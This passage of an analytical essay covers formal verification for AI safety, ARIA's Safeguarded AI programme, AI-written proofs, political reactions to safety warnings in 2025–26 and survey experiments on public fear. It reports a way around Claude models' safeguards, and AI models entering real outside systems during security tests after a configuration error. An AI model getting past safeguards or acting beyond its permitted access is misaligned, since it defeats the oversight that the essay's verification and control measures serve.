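If the patient injected herself by hand an hour ago and the pump's world model leaves this out, the proof is still valid, but she may collapse. Critics think such omissions will always happen because the world is too complicated to model. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

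Physics is probably the smallest problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that present theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems work, but that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. Human behaviour is harder still to model, and they concede that a model which predicted it accurately would itself amount to a general AI.

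They propose that designers list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and prove that the specification holds in every case. The pump's verifier does this when it allows for every response between 20 and 50 points. The drawback, as with the pump at 300, is that fewer actions pass as the model includes more possibilities.

Another reply is to put a number on the doubt. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will in fact stay safe with a probability of at least

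(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the pump makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and ε is one in 100,000. The guarantee is then 99.7 per cent for a day but only about 35 per cent for a year. These are lower limits, so the true odds may be much better, but nobody would have proved it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest guarantees that expire unless someone renews them, and monitors that look for signs that the model is wrong. The system also needs a simple backup, because it is not safe to switch off a self-driving car in traffic or to leave a diabetic without insulin for long.

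They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is clever but not very reassuring, because the AI would need only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's model might also be inside a neural network where nobody can read it.

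Their better answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one the assumptions are written down, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That seems right as a defense of the method, but it does little to justify the word "guaranteed".

### Writing down what counts as harm

Specifications are routine for devices like the pump but much harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could substitute something easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden subjects. But a substitute that works well in ordinary use may fail once a capable system searches for ways to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

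Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means for the car's camera to recognise one correctly. Designers can also forbid some harmless actions to be sure of forbidding the harmful ones.

They also require that a specification, unlike an ordinary objective, be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing. The earlier machine divided ten units between *x* and a forgotten *y*, and set *y* to 0. A specification that required *y* to be at least 3 would limit the damage by stopping the machine at *x* = 7, but somebody would have to remember *y* to write that requirement.

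### The undecidability objection

Russell had already raised Turing's result about programs that may never stop as an obstacle. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a discouraging extension of it, which showed that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

A perfect safety checker would let us determine whether any program P stops. We could seal P off from the insulin pump and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, empties the whole insulin reservoir into the patient. The new program is dangerous if and only if P stops, so checking its safety would tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so a perfect safety checker can't exist.

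Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but engineers can manage without one. A verifier can reject every program that comes without a proof, as in proof-carrying code. It will reject many safe programs, including some for which no proof exists, but it will never accept one that violates the specification. Designers can also restrict themselves to programs simple enough to prove things about. A limit on running time removes the obstacle in principle, because a computer could then try every case, but for most programs this would take far too long.

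Yampolskiy concludes that even if somebody built a safe advanced AI, proving it safe would be impossible. Undecidability doesn't establish this, because a particular program could still be provably safe. Goertzel has a more practical doubt, suspecting that the only general AI anyone could prove safe would be a fictitious one that needed far more computing power than anybody could supply. No theorem refutes this, and the restricted designs to which Rice's theorem doesn't apply may well be too weak to compete with neural networks.

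### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. An early description, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gave the goal as gaining all the economic and social benefits of advanced AI at the lowest possible risk. A government was thus funding research on the basis of the mitigation argument.

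ARIA's original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications in areas such as energy and medicine. It hoped to show that useful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper", which lets through only outputs that come with a proof. ARIA would then try to build agreement that powerful AI should run only this way.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists numerous theory teams, many working on category theory (an abstract mathematics of how things combine) or probability. Together they were to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In April 2025, ARIA chose nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another group, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical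 supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have the skills that the programme meant to train. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team for the training work. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA stopped the work and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the mathematical tools.

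ARIA also cancelled the second round of its applications in the physical world because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the speed of progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only if everyone has to use it, and nobody has to if an equally powerful model is available without one. Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants to strengthen the things that AI might attack.

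The programme's first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for teams that build verified products, which other teams will attack with AI tools. An earlier DARPA project is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

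By May 2026 the programme had produced mathematical theory, models and studies of possible uses, but Ammann still described working demonstrations on important systems as a goal. The programme ends in late 2027. It has not really tested the original idea, because ARIA dropped the gatekeeper for practical and political reasons before anyone had built one. Ammann also says it is an open question how much AI can help with proofs if it turns out to be unreliable.

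### AI-written proofs in 2026

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which Tegmark and Omohundro say took "gargantuan effort". *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines of code per person per year.

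In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explained why AI might change this. Language models often make things up, but this does little harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. The checker is itself a small program that people can verify. In mathematics, for example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines for it in 11 days.

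Software followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That averages almost 1.5 million lines per library, about seven times the length of the seL4 proof.

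The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs to try to make them crash. Claude turned such tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 test programs, that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have established this. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

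The comparison with seL4 slightly overstates what the newer work achieved. The people who verified seL4 proved that its code does what its specification describes, which is much stronger than proving that it never crashes. An image library that never crashes but turns every photograph upside down could still pass Claude's test. The newer theorems also concern a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip, a type far less common than the x86 chips in most servers and many personal computers. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering everything that a complete program does on an x86 machine. Both newer projects examined the compiled program that the computer runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

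Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would soon do most of the work of proof. The remaining difficulty is the step they reserved for people. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's products and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short requests. They call this very good news, but add that it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But Ammann, who has no such interest, also writes that trust now rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

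Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks engineers have become interested in proofs partly because they no longer understand the programs that AI writes for them. That is a good reason to want a proof, but also to worry about who writes the specification. If the same AI writes both the code and the specification, and nobody reads either, a proof will show only that code people don't understand meets a specification they don't understand. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), an enthusiast for the technique admits that hearing a system is formally verified gives him little confidence, since such systems can still have bugs.

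### Correct code and beneficial machines

Suppose an AI company proved that the software running its language model never crashes and never reveals one user's data to another. Both proofs would be useful, but the model could still tell a diabetic to take ten times her usual dose, because the proofs cover the program that runs the neural network, not the advice the network produces. Ruling out such advice would require a specification of good medical advice and a world model that includes the patient.

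Proving that a system is safe does not prove that it is beneficial. Russell's theorem compares how well things go with the machine and without it, counting everything people care about. The closest equivalent in Ammann's plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. That limit covers only the harms someone has specified and does not measure any good the system does. A system could stay within it and still leave people worse off in a way nobody had specified.

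Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to join the two approaches. The world model could be an assistance game, and the specification could be that the AI system is "provably beneficial" to the person in it. The verifier would then have to prove this of an actual system. The result would fit Russell's phrase much better, but it would depend on the same assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals their preferences, and it would face all the difficulties of verification. It also would not settle whose preferences count when people disagree. ARIA has a separate line of research on how to consult the people a specification affects and combine their views about acceptable risk.

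Narrower guarantees are more realistic, and some would be useful even if the larger project fails. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a verified remote off-switch. The off-switch would come close to the small, checked module that Carey wanted. Verification would ensure that the switch works, but people would still have to work out when to use it.

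## Political reactions to safety warnings in 2025 and 2026

In 2015, ITIF predicted that alarm about AI would make legislators wary and cause research funding to dry up. By 2025, politicians were responding to warnings about AI systems that companies were already selling. These warnings were far louder than those of 2015, and some came from the heads of leading AI companies, so 2025 and 2026 test the prediction much better than 2015 did. Governments often treated AI research, AI companies and safety work quite differently, so whether the prediction held depends on whose support is in question.

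### Vance at the Paris summit

A successor to the Bletchley Park safety summit met in Paris in February 2025 under a new name, the AI Action Summit. J.D. Vance, the new American vice president, said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He complained that such conferences were often "too risk averse" and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His best-known line, which heads The Spectator's copy of the speech, *Read*, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

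Vance's complaint is closely related to the funding argument, but he expected alarm to lead to rules rather than budget cuts. He also said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", an accusation his allies repeated much more angrily in 2026. According to favorable coverage in The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, he conceded that not all safety concerns should "go out the window".

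Vance had heard the safety warnings, but in his speech he still promised AI more support. He boasted that the United States would probably receive over half of the roughly $700 billion that forecasters expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. Safety work lost official favour instead, which pleased American business. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the speech "a much-needed paradigm shift".

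AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) describes a widening rift in which Europe was tightening its rules while the United States wanted a hands-off approach. European politicians had heard the same warnings as Vance, so party politics and economic interest probably explain the difference better than anything AI researchers had said. Trump had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the laws Vance singled out were European rules about online content and privacy, which have little to do with catastrophes. This makes it hard to conclude that the warnings had backfired on the people who gave them.

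### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the government body that tests advanced models from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Britain had also just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, saying it lacked "practical clarity". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* presented both decisions as hints that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation.

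The official explanation was different. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". It would study how people might use AI for weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a fuller account to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) set out the government's hopes for growth through AI and then wrote that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". This is almost exactly Russell's mitigation argument, even though Kyle was removing "safety" from the institute's name. He also kept loss of control on the agenda, citing a warning that some risks might come "from the models themselves".

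Research on bias lost out most clearly. Kyle left it to other parts of his department and said the institute's work had never centred on it. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was still disappointed. UKAuthority quotes him as describing a pivot away from safety and towards national security.

On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The complaint was odd because CAISI's main technical job is to test AI systems for national security threats. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. He also gave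 it tasks that have little to do with safety, such as opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". Lutnick's list of tasks supports both readings, so the budgets are a useful check.

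In Britain, the government set aside £240 million for the institute in June 2025 as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025), Kyle's former department, says the money is spread evenly over four years and is enough to maintain current operations. In the United States, the administration first proposed cutting about $628 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency (NIST, 2025). Congress instead gave the agency $1.85 billion for 2026, including $55 million for work on AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. For 2027, the administration wants to cut the agency again but give CAISI much more, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

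| Budget line | Earlier figure | Planned or requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m (2025/26) | £60m (2029/30) | −9% |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science | £8,811m (2025/26) | £9,986m (2029/30) | +13% |
| ARIA | £184m (2025/26) | £400m (2029/30) | +117% |
| CAISI | $11m (2026) | $28m (2027) | +155% |
| NIST laboratory programmes, including CAISI | $844m (2026) | $729m (2027) | −14% |

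These figures are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the British institute's £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices (60 ÷ 1.02⁴ ≈ 55.4), a sixth less than it had that year. British ministers were therefore planning a modest real-terms cut to their safety institute while spending more on science in general. The American government was doing nearly the opposite. Neither government was abandoning AI, and neither cut its budget because of warnings about extinction.

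The new names may have made the work easier to fund, though nobody can know what CAISI would have received under its old name. An administration that disliked the word "safety" asked for two and a half times as much money for "standards and innovation", but Gates and Szakal say the increase is for American "marketplace dominance" as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

After the renaming, the UK government also opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers working on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000. It justified the fund partly by the need for public trust in AI. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including the software company Workday, asked Congress for more money for CAISI and its parent agency, similarly arguing that studying AI's risks could build public trust and so "foster continued innovation".

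### Russell and the Chernobyl remark

In February 2026 Russell spoke at a conference in Delhi held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him repeating what the head of an AI company had told him privately, that the scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. The article presents the phrase as Russell's own warning. Russell said that nearly all the leading chief executives admitted the danger privately and that some wished they could stop. According to him, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said so publicly.

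In 2019, Russell used Chernobyl as an example of what AI developers should avoid. The unnamed executive who spoke to him was prepared to accept such a disaster if it led to regulation, which is a striking change and makes sense only for someone who thinks the likely alternative is far worse. Nobody can check an anonymous remark, however, and the executive might have had reasons to tell Russell what he wanted to hear.

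The remark also implies that a decade of warnings had failed to persuade governments, and that only a disaster would. Russell made the more modest request that governments decide how much risk they would accept for each kind of harm. Four months later the American government intervened, although no disaster had occurred.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing the most powerful models. The testing was supposed to be voluntary, and the order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched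 both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of American officials using export controls this way.

Amazon had reportedly told officials about a way around the models' safeguards, and the officials were worried about China, according to RANE (2026), a political risk analysis firm. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details, that the weakness its staff had seen was narrow, and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any workaround. It argued that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process set out in law.

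The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back online the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks, but the order did not affect any research grants. It is hard to say whether the order was a response to talk of danger or to events. The immediate cause was an event, a demonstration that somebody could get past a safeguard. But the government had been interested in such models since April, when Anthropic announced that an earlier version of Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. If GPT-5.5 really had the same abilities, as Anthropic said, then officials singled out the company that had talked most about danger, which would support Atkinson's argument.

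Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a less flattering suspicion, that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were punishing an enemy. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight since February with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. This may be partly true, but it doesn't easily explain OpenAI's treatment, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider launch had to wait until officials approved it in July. At least some officials were probably worried about what the models could do.

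Critics on both the left and the right concluded that companies now needed permission to release a powerful model, whatever the executive order said. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as did the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy". The administration had come to office promising to leave AI companies alone, but it was now deciding case by case what they could sell.

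The episode also gives the mitigation argument some support. Customers lost a useful product because of a flaw in its safeguards, and better safeguards might have kept it on sale. But if the flaw was as trivial as Anthropic claimed, they lost it to an overreaction, the kind of reaction Atkinson had warned about. The government published no evidence that would settle how serious the flaw was.

### The test incidents and the call to slow down

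In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reported four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents during testing.

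These were actual events, though the public learned of them only because companies chose to disclose them. None approached the scale of Chernobyl, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes them as "piling pressure on governments" to regulate AI. In Washington, members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts to deal with dangerous models.

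On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of public posts because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". The posts had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Amodei, Coxon's former boss, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that asked AI developers to coordinate to slow their progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed pacing, as more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had done in July.

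Johnston cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. On its face, this is strong evidence that warnings can affect public opinion, since Coxon's resignation didn't change the technology. But his posts might have gone unnoticed in a quiet year. His readers had been reading about break-ins for over a month, and Anthropic made its latest disclosure the day after he resigned.

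The Trump administration responded with hostility. Trump rejected an international slowdown and wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Officials aimed most of their attacks at effective altruism. Oxford philosophers founded this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its followers work on AI safety. A Pentagon account endorsed "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under-secretaries, who called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini attributes the hostility to fears that China would overtake the United States and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market which AI companies had pushed up.

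The White House again withdrew its support from the people giving the warnings, but its support for building AI did not change. The attacks do not seem to have calmed the public, since Forlini reports that hostility to AI grew after they began.

### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Critics gave two reasons for distrusting the warnings, and different evidence bears on each. One is that AI companies spread fear for their own benefit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this theory. In the first, talk of danger is advertising, because a machine capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In the second, talk of extinction distracts newspapers from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. Vance had hinted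 at this third version in Paris.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, thinks all three are clearly false. He points out that people with nothing to sell are equally worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. Some of the people warning of the danger also risked or gave up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up more.

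Alexander also shows that Amodei held these views long before he had a company to promote. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei discussed at length with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He called for much the same thing in his 2026 essay.

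Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and the events of June support him. If Anthropic had hoped that talk of danger would lead to friendly regulation, it instead got the harshest intervention any American AI company had faced.

This is a convincing reply to the charge of insincerity. It is a much weaker answer to Vance's original complaint, which was about who gains from regulation rather than anyone's motives. A law that requires expensive tests could favour large companies even if their leaders proposed it sincerely. Whether it does depends on the details of the law, not on how long Amodei has held his opinions.

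The other reason for distrust is closer to Atkinson's. The investor Steve Eisman accused AI executives of trying to "manufacture a crisis". Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, thinks that the executives' campaign has made the public more anxious about an already unpopular technology. This could be true even if every warning is sincere and correct, so Alexander's evidence about motives does not count against it. But people also disliked AI in 2026 for other reasons, including the break-ins, the threat to their jobs and the data centres being built near their homes, and Wilkins does not try to separate the effect of these from the effect of the warnings.

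### Who paid for the backlash

Supporters of regulation made a similar accusation in return. Johnston, who writes in support of AI safety, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts attacking safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", others linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine lines of attack had existed for a long time and became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

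He traces much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups such as Leading the Future, which the AI industry helps fund. These groups want to prevent regulation, so they had an interest in making its supporters look like extremists.

Johnston's data can't show that anyone coordinated the posts. He chose the accounts because they were already promoting the attacks, so they are weak evidence of how much of the wider criticism came from industry. Annoyance at a famous resignation could also explain the sudden increase in posts after it. He found heavy posters with no known links to AI companies, and a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as industry hype. He concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism. Both sides had paid advocates and sincere ones, and who paid for a post is not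 evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

The industry's money may matter more for how legislators behave. Atkinson expected them to be afraid of supporting AI, but Wilkins reports that politicians in both parties were reluctant to act against AI companies just before the November elections, even though many of their voters wanted them to. He quotes a complaint that the industry spends "huge amounts of money" on defeating candidates who favour regulation. Hardly anyone in 2015 would have predicted that AI companies would become rich enough to frighten Congress, and their wealth may be the main reason the second step of Atkinson's argument failed in the United States.

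### Britain's budget of October 2026

British ministers responded to the events of the same summer by increasing funding. On 24 October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. If that covers the same four years as the earlier £240 million, the institute's budget will rise by half, more than reversing the squeeze planned in 2025. The Treasury justified the increase with the mitigation argument, writing that the economic opportunities "will only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats.

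The package also included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for a national cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems. With the institute's share, security spending came to £415 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. Support for AI companies also grew, with another £60 million for the government's fund for investing in British AI firms.

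Much of Britain's security money pays for both controlling AI and enabling it, which Atkinson had treated as alternatives. The new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect dangerous pathogens, with up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose models had alarmed the government. The cyber defence programme will rely on AI agents.

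## Surveys, experiments and funding figures

According to the funding argument, warnings about AI frighten the public, and that fear leads to smaller research budgets. Researchers have measured the fear far more often than the effect on budgets, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other. Someone who reads a warning might worry more about AI, want the government to regulate it, turn against AI research, or object to funding that research through taxes, and any of these can happen without the others.

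In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among the 84 people who were very positive about AI, 43 per cent agreed, so wanting more regulation is a poor sign that somebody wants less AI.

### Experiments with frightening messages

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 Americans a definition of AI and randomly assigned them to also read a hopeful sentence, a frightening one, both or neither (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). The hopeful sentence was about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems. The frightening one mentioned many dangers and ended with the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

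Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, public funding for AI research, and a complete ban on AI. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read neither sentence 2.50, and those who read the frightening one 2.41. The difference of 0.18 between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who read neither sentence.

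The relevant comparison for the funding argument is between a warning and silence, and support was 0.09 lower after the warning. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers, the true effect could plausibly lie between a loss of about 0.21 and a gain of 0.03. An experiment would need around 1,700 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.09. Bingaman and colleagues can therefore rule out a collapse in support after a one-sentence warning, but not a slight fall.

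They also tested pictures, which had no clear effect by themselves. The lowest average, 2.22, came from people who saw the frightening sentence next to pictures of film villains such as the Terminator, but it was still slightly on the supportive side of neutral. Tegmark and Soares, who had both complained about journalists' robot pictures, may have been right to object to them.

Because the score is an average, we can't tell whether public funding lost more support than AI development did. A single sentence is also very little exposure compared with years of news. In a similar experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024, some participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's risks, while others read only a definition. Support for developing AI was reportedly 0.67 points lower on a seven-point scale among those who read the article. Their support for federal regulation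 was 0.21 points higher, and they trusted science a little less.

That article was mostly about jobs, health care, surveillance and schools. It is therefore better evidence for Atkinson's 2016 complaint, which also covered warnings about bias and unemployment, than for the claim that talk of extinction is especially damaging. An equally long article about AI's benefits raised support for development but did not reduce support for regulation.

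Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in three rounds between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then another 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human survival, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

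Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. On a five-point scale, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 in the first round and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first round and 0.12 in the third, although the later increase is not significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

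One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second round, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after the correction. The effect did not reappear in the larger third round, so it was probably due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi found that frightening headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, though people still worried more about present harms. This is good evidence about worry, but none of the 19 outcomes measured was support for AI research or its funding. Some participants answered questions about AI policy and a petition for responsible development, which are closer to support for regulation.

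Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a stronger treatment. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe.

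The researchers report these changes as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had changed people's views than if it had not. For the answers about testing, the factor was about 37. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not how much they changed. This part of the experiment had no control group, since the researchers compared each reader's answers only with that reader's earlier ones.

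The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for anyone who gives warnings to win support for safety research, because a reader who decides that testing doesn't work may see no point in funding it or may think it needs much more money. Hou and colleagues did not ask readers which view they held. Oddly, they found no clear change in whether people expected to lose control of AI, perhaps because they asked different questions before and after the reading.

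Warnings about extinction may be less effective than warnings about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to take part in governing AI, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, because people prefer not to think about death and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They report that concern rises when the message is about losing jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, Atkinson overestimated how much talk of apocalypse turns the public against AI, and had more to fear from complaints about everyday harms.

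*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments on support for research itself, both using an encouraging message. Telling people about agreement among scientists raised their support for AI research indirectly. The message made people perceive more agreement, which made their beliefs about AI more favourable and more hopeful, and these were associated with support for research. A public quarrel among scientists over whether AI will kill everyone might lower support, though that is only a guess.

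### Attitudes to federal funding

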